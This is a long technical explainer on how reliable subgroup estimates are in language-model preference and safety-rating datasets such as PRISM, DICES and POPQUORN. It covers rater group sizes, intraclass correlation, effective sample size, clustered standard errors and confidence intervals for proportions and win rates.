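# Statistical reliability of subgroup estimates in demographically annotated preference data

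## Preference datasets that record who the rater is, and how few raters each group has

Companies that build AI language models collect human judgements of what the models write, both to train the models and to compare them. Many of these datasets contain only the judgements. A smaller number also record each rater's age, gender, ethnicity, religion or country, so an analyst can check whether different groups prefer different models, or whether one group judges the same chatbot reply unsafe more often than another.

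If a difference between groups' judgements is real, a model tuned to the average of everyone's judgements will serve some groups worse than others. If the difference comes from chance, a developer who acts on it is adjusting the model to the habits of a dozen or so individuals. Telling the two apart depends heavily on how many people each group contains. Groups often have fewer than twenty people in PRISM and DICES, the two public datasets that are the main cases here.

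### One conversation and its raters

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that of 104 raters in the United States, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. The share who judged it unsafe was 36% among the 25 White raters and 70% among the 23 Black raters.

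The people who judge are the raters, and the conversation they judge is the item. In other datasets, an item may be a single response or a pair of responses. Raters who share one recorded attribute form a subgroup, and those who share two or more, such as Black women, form an intersectional subgroup. The 34-percentage-point gap is the observed difference between two subgroups. The analyst uses it to estimate the true group difference, which is the gap that would appear if all the Black and White people whom these raters represent had judged the conversation.

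This estimate is rough, because those percentages amount to 9 White raters and 16 Black raters saying "unsafe". If two more White raters and two fewer Black raters had said so, the figures would be 44% and 61%, and the gap would be half as large. Shifts of that size are common when one recruits another 25 White and 23 Black raters from the same populations. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It also comes from the choice of items, since another set of conversations would have produced somewhat different results.

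A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, such ranges would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Wilson's method, a standard calculation for proportions, gives an interval of about 20% to 55% for the White raters and about 49% to 84% for the Black raters. The corresponding interval for the gap between the two groups is about 5 to 55 percentage points. The data on this conversation therefore favour a real difference but leave its size very uncertain. These intervals also don't account for how Homan and colleagues chose the conversation, which they picked as an illustration from a collection of 1,340.

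A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its response, so a model preferred in 12 of 20 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same item the same label. Two subgroups can have poor agreement even when their overall rates match, for example if each calls a third of all conversations unsafe but they object to largely different conversations. The usual measures of agreement subtract the matches expected by chance.

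### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The work ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and their views of AI. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

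The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with only the highest-scoring model. From the second turn onwards, the participant rated two replies from that model, so only the opening turn compares different models. Four scores in an opening turn give six pairwise comparisons, which can be used to compute win rates.

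The result was 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people, an average of just under six each. The other 104 participants completed only the survey. The group counts below include those 104, so they are upper limits on the number of raters in each group.

For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific provided samples matched to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, and guaranteed that they were representative only if they included at least 300 people. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues set up separate studies by country, distributed participant places across world regions and balanced men and women where they could. The minimum of 300 applies to the whole national sample, so it does little to ensure enough raters from small groups. In a sample that mirrors the population, a group that makes up 4% of the country supplies 12 of 300 people.

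Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. These are the counts that Kirk and colleagues gave, with region meaning region of birth:

| Attribute | Largest groups | Smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | White 969; Black or African 122; Hispanic or Latino 122 | Middle Eastern or Arab 14; Indigenous 8 |
| Religion | Non-religious 762; Christian 487 | Jewish 42; Muslim 31; Buddhist 12; Hindu, Sikh and folk religion 6 or fewer each |
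| Age | 25–34 years 454; 18–24 years 297 | 55–64 years 197; 65 and over 106 |
| Gender | Male 757; female 718 | Non-binary 21 |
| Region | United States 338; Europe 313; United Kingdom 292 | Asia 60; Middle East 50; Canada 50 |

Age groups and binary genders are well represented, but only the two or three largest religious and ethnic categories are. Representation by country of birth is worse, with only nine countries supplying more than 19 participants each. India, Japan and South Korea supply nine each, China four, and more than twenty countries just one each.

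Merging countries into regions puts more raters in each group, but it also changes what the group represents. In PRISM, 47 of the 50 participants in the Middle East group were born in Israel, so findings about "the Middle East" are mostly about Israelis, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledged. The 60 participants born in Asia come from fifteen places, with at most nine people from each. Kirk and colleagues reported that the model llama-7b fell seven places in the ranking among participants in Asia, but that result describes a mixture that no actual population resembles.

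Sorting the written answers into groups adds a smaller uncertainty. Participants gave 264 distinct descriptions of their ethnicity. Two of the researchers checked these against the ethnicity some participants had already given Prolific. They initially disagreed on 20 of 343 combinations, which they settled by discussion. Reclassifying a few people could noticeably change a group of 14, but not one of 969.

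A small group of raters compares any two models only a few times. Fourteen raters averaging a little under six conversations each produce about 80 in total. Even if four models replied every time, that would give about 480 pairwise comparisons. Twenty-one models form 210 possible pairs, so the group would compare each pair a little over twice on average. The same rough calculation for the whole dataset gives nearly 230 comparisons per pair.

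### DICES

The DICES data contain safety ratings rather than choices between models. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Raters read each conversation, which had at most five turns, and answered questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of content policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that rater's verdict as unsafe.

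The larger sample, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater saw only part of the sample, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The smaller sample, DICES-350, has 350 conversations and 123 raters, all in the United States, who each rated every conversation. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, so both samples have far more raters per item than usual.

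After the team removed 19 raters from DICES-350 for low-quality work, the remaining 36,400 verdicts came from only 104 people. Signs of low-quality work included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Based on the published totals before and after, the team removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Removing careless raters is sensible, but in groups this small it also changes who represents the group.

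Aroyo and colleagues had planned for equal groups. They wanted 120 raters, ten in each of the twelve combinations of three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Some of the people they recruited were multiracial, a fifth category, and the rest did not spread evenly. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a paper on measuring disagreement between groups, published the breakdown of the 104 raters who remained:

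| Race or ethnicity | All raters | Women | Men | Raters per age group (smallest to largest of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 9 | 12 | 4 to 12 |
| Black | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 to 13 |
| Latine | 22 | 12 | 10 | 6 to 9 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 4 | 9 | 2 to 6 |
| White | 25 | 16 | 9 | 2 to 18 |

The table gives only the range for age because the two papers report different sizes for the age groups. Aroyo and colleagues counted 49 raters in the youngest group and 27 in the oldest, while Prabhakaran and colleagues' cells add up to 34 and 42 for those groups, so it is uncertain which age label belongs to which cell. The cells are small either way, since 104 raters across fifteen cells average about seven per cell.

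Each additional attribute makes the groups smaller. Of the 104 raters in DICES-350, 23 are Black and 7 are Black men, and splitting those 7 by age leaves an average of two or three people per group. Crossing race, gender and age produces 30 groups with an average of between three and four raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the combinations of race and gender, which have 4 to 16 raters each, but judged some combinations of race and age too small to assess.

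A much larger pool also yields very small groups after one or two more divisions. PRISM has 122 Black participants. If gender and age were distributed among them as in the whole dataset, about 58 would be women, and about four of those women would be 65 or older. Kirk and colleagues said that for such divisions they were "under-powered to test so many sparse combinations". Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists, so an underpowered comparison that finds no difference is poor evidence that the groups agree.

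### Shared items and self-chosen prompts

The number of raters is one limit on a group comparison. Another is whether the groups judged the same things.

Every rater in DICES-350 rated the same 350 conversations, so if Black raters call more of them unsafe than White raters do, the explanation cannot be that they read worse conversations. The complete overlap also makes it straightforward to calculate agreement between any two people or groups. However, the results cover only those 350 conversations, all of which are attempts to provoke a chatbot and nearly 22% of which are about race. Adding raters would not show whether the same gap appears on ordinary conversations, or even on a different selection of hostile ones.

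PRISM participants each wrote their own prompts, so they mostly did not judge the same things. A model may score worse with one group because that group dislikes how it writes, or because the group asks about subjects the model handles badly. Kirk and colleagues gave an invented example in which men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 has little knowledge of the subject. Topics did vary by group in PRISM. When they modelled which topics people raised, allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients for personal attributes were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older participants talked more about elections and travel.

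A search for near-identical prompts found clusters that different people had written independently. In one, 7 religious and 7 non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. Comparing groups within a cluster holds the question fixed, but this cluster has only 7 people per group, and participants still did not necessarily see the same models.

For their model rankings, Kirk and colleagues kept only participants with equal numbers of conversations of each type, which left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations. This balanced the three broad types, but not the topics within them, and excluded 150 of the 1,396 people who had held conversations. The team deliberately gave participants free choice to see how different people use these systems without a script, and they acknowledge that this limits statistical power.

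DICES-990 falls between the two designs. Its raters rated conversations from the same set, but each saw only some of them (about 420 on average), so two raters may share many items or few. In D3, about 4,300 people across eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness, and these raters also shared batches of items.

### Old models and current group sizes

The systems in these data are obsolete, so which of them a given group preferred or found unsafe is now mainly of historical interest. PRISM's 21 models include GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and small open models such as Zephyr-7B, and when Kirk and colleagues published, they already listed newer systems that had come out too late to include. The DICES conversations come from a corpus that Google built for LaMDA, a dialogue model it described in 2022.

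Estimating anything for a small group is still difficult. Newer datasets such as HUMAINE have more raters, but researchers also want to study finer groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset on the safety of AI-generated images. It has 637 raters, about six times as many as DICES-350. Its designers balanced them across 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, which leaves about 21 people in each. In a group of 21, one person changing their answer moves a percentage by almost five points.

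## How many independent observations a group really supplies

Counting answers makes DICES-350 look enormous. Aroyo and colleagues put its size at 731,850 ratings, which is 123 raters times 350 conversations times 17 answers about each. Even with one verdict per conversation and the careless raters gone, the 23 Black raters supply 8,050 verdicts. Suppose they call 30% of conversations unsafe. The textbook formula for independent observations then gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. (The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate.)

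That formula works only if the verdicts are independent. A rater who found most of the first 50 conversations unsafe will probably find many of the other 300 unsafe too, so those 300 verdicts add little information about Black raters in general. If recruitment had happened to bring in one more strict person, the group would have gained 350 strict verdicts at once.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

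Suppose each rater has a personal leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe", and everything else about a rating varies independently. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance σ² that comes from those leanings. It is also the correlation between one rater's ratings of two items.

When k raters give m ratings each, the leanings average out over k people, while everything else averages out over km ratings. The variance of the group's mean is therefore:

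ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km) = (σ²/km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With km independent ratings it would be just σ²/km. Dividing km by the extra factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

However large m becomes, this never exceeds k/ρ.

If ρ is 0.2, the extra factor for 23 raters each judging 350 conversations is 1 + 349 × 0.2 = 70.8, so their 8,050 verdicts carry about as much information as 114 independent ones. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 8.4, the square root of 70.8, and correcting it raises it from half a percentage point to 4.3 points.

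Each rater's first ten conversations supply most of the independent information. One conversation per rater gives 23 independent observations, and ten give about 82. The other 340 conversations per rater raise the total only to 114, close to the maximum of 115. For a single conversation, like the "lynching tree" exchange, m is 1 and the number of raters needs no correction.

### An estimate of ρ from DICES

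Homan and colleagues did not report an intraclass correlation, but one can be calculated from their simplest model of the DICES verdicts. The model has a term for each rater and one for each conversation, on an underlying scale of perceived unsafety where the residual variance is fixed at 1. The published standard deviations are 2.329 for raters and 2.439 for conversations. Because the table presents its estimates as odds ratios, these two also appear to be exponentiated. If so, their logarithms, 0.85 and 0.89, are the actual standard deviations, and raters and conversations together account for 60% of the variance, close to the 59% that Homan and colleagues reported separately. Without taking logarithms, the share would be 92%.

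The rater share is about 0.28 on the underlying scale. Reducing opinions to "unsafe" or "not unsafe" discards information and lowers the correlation to about 0.17, if roughly 27% of verdicts are unsafe, as the model's thresholds imply. By the formula above, the 8,050 verdicts are then equivalent to about 80 independent observations on the underlying scale and about 135 as yes-or-no answers. An assumed ρ of 0.2 is therefore about right for DICES, though the estimate pools 252 raters from India and the United States and could differ within any one group.

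In the two larger models that Homan and colleagues fitted to the full dataset, the rater share stays between 0.27 and 0.32 even with race, gender, age and education included, although those models leave out raters who did not state their race. Most of the variation between raters is therefore between people who share the same recorded attributes, so the raters in a group of 23 still differ considerably from one another.

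The term "intraclass correlation" is used in two ways. In work on reliability, such as *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), it usually means the share of variance between items, and a high value is good because it shows that raters agree on which items score high. Here it means the share of variance between raters, and a higher value leaves a group with fewer independent observations. In DICES the two shares are similar, about 0.32 for items and 0.28 for raters.

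### Raters, items and the residual

The effective sample size formula puts item differences in with "everything else", as if each rater saw different items. When all raters share the same items, that isn't quite right. *How Far Are We?* (2026), a comparison of language models with human experts in a mathematical modelling contest, gives the standard two-way model, in which a rating is an overall mean plus an item effect, a rater effect and a residual. If k raters all rate the same m items, the variance of their mean is:

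(rater variance)/k + (item variance)/m + (residual variance)/(km)

With 23 raters, 350 conversations and the DICES estimates, the rater part makes up about 93% of the total, the conversation part 7% and the residual less than 0.5%. The effective sample size drops from about 80 to 75.

Given this split, doubling the number of conversations to 700 would reduce the standard error by about 2%, whereas doubling the number of raters to 46 would reduce it by 27%. Spreading the same 8,050 verdicts across 230 raters, each judging 35 of the 350 conversations, would reduce it by about 60%. Homan and colleagues recommended using fewer items per rater and more raters per item when money is short. Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work.

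The residual combines carelessness or imprecision with a person's particular reaction to a particular item. PRISM gives limited evidence of their sizes, because models sometimes produced word-for-word identical replies. In 44 cases the same participant scored identical replies to the same prompt, and Kirk and colleagues found a median difference of 1 point on the 100-point scale and a mean of 5.8. In 40 cases different people scored an identical prompt and reply, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Many of these exchanges were greetings, and the repeated replies mostly appeared side by side, which makes consistent scoring easier. Still, slider imprecision looks small compared with the differences between people, so asking the same participants to score the same replies again would gain very little.

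### What cancels when two groups are compared

A hard or shocking conversation raises the "unsafe" rate of everyone who reads it. If two groups read the same conversations, the shared part of that effect is in both averages and disappears on subtraction. For groups of k₁ and k₂ raters, the variance of the observed gap is:

(rater variance) × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂) + (gap variance)/m + (residual variance) × (1/k₁m + 1/k₂m)

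The gap variance in the middle term measures how much the difference between the two groups changes from item to item, which statisticians call group-by-item interaction.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same cancellation for two language models that answer the same test questions. In its example, where the models' scores correlate at 0.5, working with the difference on each question reduces the variance by a third. Sharing conversations helps much less when comparing two groups of raters, because the raters' own leanings do not cancel. With the DICES variances, it reduces the standard error of the gap between 23 Black and 25 White raters by only about 4%. If both groups call about 30% of conversations unsafe and ρ is 0.2, the standard error of that gap is about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if one treats all the verdicts as independent. An observed gap of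 5 points would then be less than one standard error, but treating the verdicts as independent would make it appear to be about seven.

Shared items mainly protect comparisons between groups from bias. In PRISM, participants choose their own prompts, so item effects do not cancel. Chance differences between prompts average out as the number of prompts grows, but consistent differences in topic between groups remain. Win rates reduce this bias somewhat because the models in an opening turn all answer the same prompt. A prompt that lowers every reply's score equally leaves the winner unchanged, but a prompt that suits one model better can change it.

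Group-by-item interaction remains in both designs. If the gap between two groups varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this variation contributes under 1 point to the standard error when averaged over 350 conversations, but nearly 5 points when averaged over ten. Adding raters does not reduce it. DICES shows signs of such interaction. In one of Homan and colleagues' models, the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater gives an "unsafe" verdict rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rises by only 11 points. There were ten Indigenous raters, so the size of that contrast is very uncertain.

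### Which raters and which items the result is about

Whether a source of variance belongs in the standard error depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Miller asks readers to imagine that test questions come from a much larger, unseen population, and *k-Rater Reliability* describes a similar choice for raters, who can be a fixed set or a random draw from a population. Combining the two choices gives four standard errors for the same percentage. The figures below use the DICES variances for 23 raters and 350 conversations, at an overall unsafe rate of 27%.

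| The claim is about | Variance that counts | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| These raters and these conversations | Residual | 0.2 |
| These raters and all similar conversations | Items, residual | 1.0 |
| All members of the group and these conversations | Raters, residual | 3.7 |
| All members of the group and all similar conversations | Raters, items, residual | 3.8 |

Reports on subgroups nearly always make claims about "Black raters" or "women", so the first two rows rarely apply. The third row is reasonable when the conversations are a fixed test set. In the fourth row, "similar" can only mean other attempts to provoke a chatbot. The same caution applies to raters, because these calculations wrongly treat 23 recruited people as a random sample of Black Americans.

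### Six comparisons from four scores

PRISM has another source of dependence. For their model rankings, Kirk and colleagues converted 25,103 scored replies into 35,320 pairwise comparisons, which makes the data appear 40% larger although participants gave no additional answers. When a participant scores four replies, those scores determine all six pairwise results. If reply A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Leaving ties aside, six independent comparisons could produce 64 different sets of results, but four scores can produce only 24 of them.

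A model's win rate is less precise than the number of comparisons suggests, because a model with one high score wins all three of its comparisons in that turn. Even if the four scores were independent and no model had an advantage, any two of those three results would have a correlation of 1/3. With m = 3 and ρ = 1/3 in the formula, the three comparisons are worth 1.8 independent ones.

Repeated ratings by the same people further reduce the number of independent observations. They hardly matter for a single pair of models, since the average pair had 168 comparisons from 158 different people. They matter more for a model's overall win rate. The average model took part in about 3,360 comparisons, but these came from about 1,200 replies scored by 791 people. The shortage is more obvious in a small group. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of ten participants, a sample had on average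 283 comparisons and 201 scored replies, but only six people had scored any given model. One participant who dislikes that model's style would be a sixth of the people whose scores determine its win rate.

### Clustered errors, resampled raters and crossed effects

The simplest remedy for a complete design such as DICES-350 is to calculate each rater's unsafe rate and treat those rates as the data. The 23 Black raters then supply 23 observations, and the ordinary standard error of their mean accounts for differences between raters.

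Clustered standard errors extend this to uneven data. The analyst starts with the naive variance of the mean and, for every pair of ratings by the same person, adds twice the product of their deviations from the overall mean, divided by the square of the total number of ratings. If a person's ratings tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

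Miller applied this to benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, corresponding to a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. The ratio can be much larger for rater data, because a single rater in DICES-350 forms a cluster of 350 ratings.

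The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements Miller's methods. Its description attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, although Miller measured it on questions about shared passages. For subgroup estimates, the analyst has to cluster by rater, because clustering by item would not account for the dependence among each rater's responses. Kirk and colleagues clustered by rater in their regressions of which topics people raised.

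Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Miller's formula does not correct for this, and in a balanced design with k clusters it understates the variance by a factor of (k − 1)/k. For the seven Black men in DICES-350, that makes the standard error about 7% too small. A worse problem is that seven people are too few to estimate precisely how much raters in the group differ from each other. If the raters' averages follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard error will typically be wrong by nearly 30% in either direction, compared with about 15% for 23 raters.

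Another remedy is to resample whole raters, a form of bootstrap. The analyst draws 23 raters from the 23 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the result using every rating from each person drawn. The spread of the results over a thousand or more repetitions estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated estimates, which would include rankings and agreement scores. Resampling can't add kinds of people who are missing from the sample, so with seven raters it has the same weaknesses.

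The choice of what to resample matters a great deal, because resampling individual ratings would reproduce the naive standard error. Kirk and colleagues drew whole participants to study how model rankings vary with sample size. But for their comparison with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, they drew 80 comparisons for each pair of models and repeated this 1,000 times. This method separates the six linked results of an opening turn and ignores who gave them, so the resulting intervals are probably too narrow.

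Resampling or clustering by rater alone supports conclusions only about the conversations in the dataset. Generalizing to other conversations requires accounting for variation among items as well. A model with crossed random effects accounts for both sources of variation by estimating a separate effect for every rater and every item. Homan and colleagues chose this approach because each conversation had many raters and each rater rated many conversations. However, their models did not let the effect of race vary freely across conversations, so they only partly account for group-by-item interaction.

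### The missing rater term in POPQUORN

Most conclusions drawn from the POPQUORN dataset depend on the choice of model. Pei and Jurgens (2023, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) built the dataset by collecting 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in the United States on four language tasks. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). Each person rated about 50 comments, for a total of 13,036 ratings.

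Pei and Jurgens then predicted the rating from gender, age, race and education, with a random effect for each comment, which allows for some comments being more offensive than others. They included no random effect for the rater. As *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) explains, such a model leaves the rater effect in the residual and treats it as independent noise. The published standard errors are therefore calculated as if 13,036 different people had each rated one comment.

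The ratings are public, so anyone can refit the model, but the published table is enough for an approximate correction. A person's race or age is the same for all 50 of their ratings, so the corrected standard error of a demographic coefficient is about √(1 + 49ρ) times the published one. Here ρ is the share of variance due to differences between raters, after the comment effect is removed. Pei and Jurgens gave no value for ρ, so the table below uses two plausible values. A z-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant at the 5% level.

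| Comparison | Coefficient | Published z | z if ρ = 0.1 | z if ρ = 0.2 | Significance lost above ρ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60–64 v. 18–25 | 0.309 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| Hispanic or Latino v. Asian | −0.405 | −5.2 | −2.1 | −1.6 | 0.12 |
| Black v. Asian | 0.184 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Non-binary v. men | −0.235 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0.06 |
| White v. Asian | −0.104 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.02 |

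The published regression has eleven significant demographic coefficients. Two remain significant if ρ is 0.1, and none do if it is 0.2. The coefficients are still reasonable estimates, and some of the differences may well be real. For instance, the gap between Black and White raters is larger than the gap between Black and Asian raters, but the table doesn't give its standard error.

The standard errors depend mainly on the number of ratings in each category, so one can also use them to estimate how many people were in each group. They suggest about eight non-binary raters and perhaps six Hispanic ones. This rough calculation ignores overlap between the attributes, but it suggests that the largest coefficient in the table, −0.405, is based on the answers of about six people.

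For POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, Pei and Jurgens again used a random effect for the question and none for the person. The omission matters less here because each of the 459 participants answered only about ten questions. With ρ at 0.2, the standard errors grow by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.3 for offensiveness, and three of the nine significant coefficients remain significant: those for Hispanic participants, people aged 50 to 54 and people with graduate degrees.

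## Confidence intervals for a group's win rates and model rankings

A group's result is often a proportion based on a small count. For example, nine of 25 raters call a conversation unsafe, or a model wins six of its ten comparisons with another model. A confidence interval that extends two standard errors either side of such a proportion can be badly wrong, and a ranking of 21 models combines many such proportions.

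### Three intervals for one proportion

Suppose x of n raters call a conversation unsafe, so the observed share is p = x/n. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Wilson's interval also uses a normal approximation, but it contains every true share π for which p lies within 1.96 standard errors of π, with the standard error computed from π and not from p. Solving that condition, with z = 1.96, gives:

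(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true share at which x or more "unsafe" verdicts would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the true share at which x or fewer would have that probability.

The three intervals differ most when a small group is unanimous. If none of the seven Black men in DICES-350 calls a conversation unsafe, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though seven people are too few to establish the rate in the whole population. Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 35% and the exact one from 0% to 41%.

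The binomial distribution shows how often each 95% interval actually contains the true share:

| Raters | True share | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 52% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 30% | 89% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 23 | 10% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| 23 | 30% | 92% | 96% | 96% |

The figure in the first row is 52% because, when one person in ten would object, nearly half of all groups of seven include no objectors. Those groups all get the zero-width interval, which misses the true value.

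Adding raters makes the normal approximation more accurate in the long run, but not steadily. If the true share is 50%, its interval covers that share 95.1% of the time with 17 raters but only 91.9% with 40, because x has to be a whole number and the interval jumps as x changes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behaviour chaotic and showed that common textbook rules for when to use the formula are unreliable. For small samples they recommended Wilson's interval or Jeffreys' interval, which has a Bayesian origin. For larger samples they preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, which amounts to adding about two "unsafe" and two "safe" verdicts before applying the textbook formula. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that Wilson's and Jeffreys' intervals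 are on average shorter than the textbook one unless the true share is near 0% or 100%.

Wilson's method is less reliable at those extremes. If 2.5% of a population would object to a conversation, the interval from seven raters contains that value only 84% of the time, because a single objection raises the lower limit to 2.6%. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is wider than necessary almost everywhere else. Wilson's method is the sensible default for most subgroup work, and the exact interval is better for very rare verdicts.

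Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar view by simulating language models answering test questions, and the arithmetic is the same with raters in place of questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to their stated coverage at every size. The bootstrap also did badly, so resampling whole raters does not make intervals from a tiny sample reliable.

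### The "lynching tree" conversation in full

Nine of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters called the conversation about "the lynching tree" unsafe. Raters who were unsure count as not having called it unsafe.

| | Observed | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White raters | 36% | 17% to 55% | 20% to 55% | 18% to 57% |
| Black raters | 70% | 51% to 88% | 49% to 84% | 47% to 87% |

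Because the shares are far from 0% and 100%, the choice of method shifts the interval limits by a few points and changes no conclusion. Every interval is at least 35 points wide.

The gap between the groups needs its own interval. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. Each group's standard error is 9.6 points, so the gap's is 13.6. Under the normal approximation, the interval is 33.6 ± 26.6, or about 7 to 60 points.

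Newcombe's method (1998) instead combines the two Wilson intervals. For the lower limit of the gap, it uses the distance from the Black raters' share down to their lower limit (20.4 points) and from the White raters' share up to their upper limit (19.5 points), because changes in those directions would shrink the gap. The square root of the sum of their squares is 28.2, and subtracting this from the 33.6-point gap gives 5.3 (the inputs shown are rounded). For the upper limit, the distances in the opposite directions are 14.8 and 15.8, which combine to 21.6, and adding this to 33.6 gives 55.2. The interval therefore runs from about 5 to 55 points.

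Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Newcombe's interval is better than the normal approximation, but they consider it harder to implement and prefer a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts by assuming that every true share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If x of a group's n raters say "unsafe", the group's true share then has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The analyst draws a few thousand values for each group, subtracts one group's values from the other's in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For this conversation, the interval is again about 5 to 55 points.

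The Bayesian version also gives a probability of about 99% that the true share is higher among Black raters. A confidence interval can't provide this probability, because it describes how the procedure performs over many samples. The 99% depends on the flat prior, but only a rather strong prior belief that the shares are equal would lower it much. Neither the 99% nor the intervals account for Homan and colleagues having picked this conversation as an illustration.

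### Overlapping intervals do not show agreement

The interval for the gap between White and Black raters excludes zero, which is evidence of a difference even though the two groups' Wilson intervals overlap. The White raters' interval ends at 55% and the Black raters' begins at 49%.

Checking whether two groups' 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between them, and analysts who use it will miss real differences. Two independent errors rarely reach their extremes in opposite directions at once. If both groups have a standard error s, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so the gap is significant at the 5% level above 2.77s. With s at 9.6 points, the thresholds are roughly 38 and 27 points. The observed gap of 34 points lies between them, so it is significant even though the intervals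 overlap.

Even when the interval for the gap includes zero, the groups may disagree considerably. Homan and colleagues described raters of different genders as split over this same conversation, with 61% of women (35 of 57) and 55% of men (26 of 47) calling it unsafe. Newcombe's interval for the six-point gap runs from 12 points higher among men to 24 points higher among women. The data therefore offer almost no support for a split, but they don't support agreement either, because they are compatible with women objecting far more often than men.

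The comparison by age is similar. Among the youngest raters (Generation Z), 55% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 67% of those in Generation X or older. Given Aroyo and colleagues' group sizes, these percentages correspond to 27 of 49 raters and 18 of 27, and the confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from −11 to 32 points. To claim that two groups agree, an analyst would first have to set the largest gap that is too small to matter, perhaps five points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin in either direction, which isn't possible with 49 and 27 raters.

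### A win rate from repeated comparisons

A win rate is also a proportion, but one person usually supplies several of the comparisons. Suppose 12 raters each make ten comparisons involving a model, and it wins 72 of the 120, or 60%. Wilson's interval with n = 120 is 51% to 68%, so the model appears to win more than half the time. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the 120 comparisons provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. Using n = 43 in the same formula widens the interval to 45% to 73%, which includes an even split.

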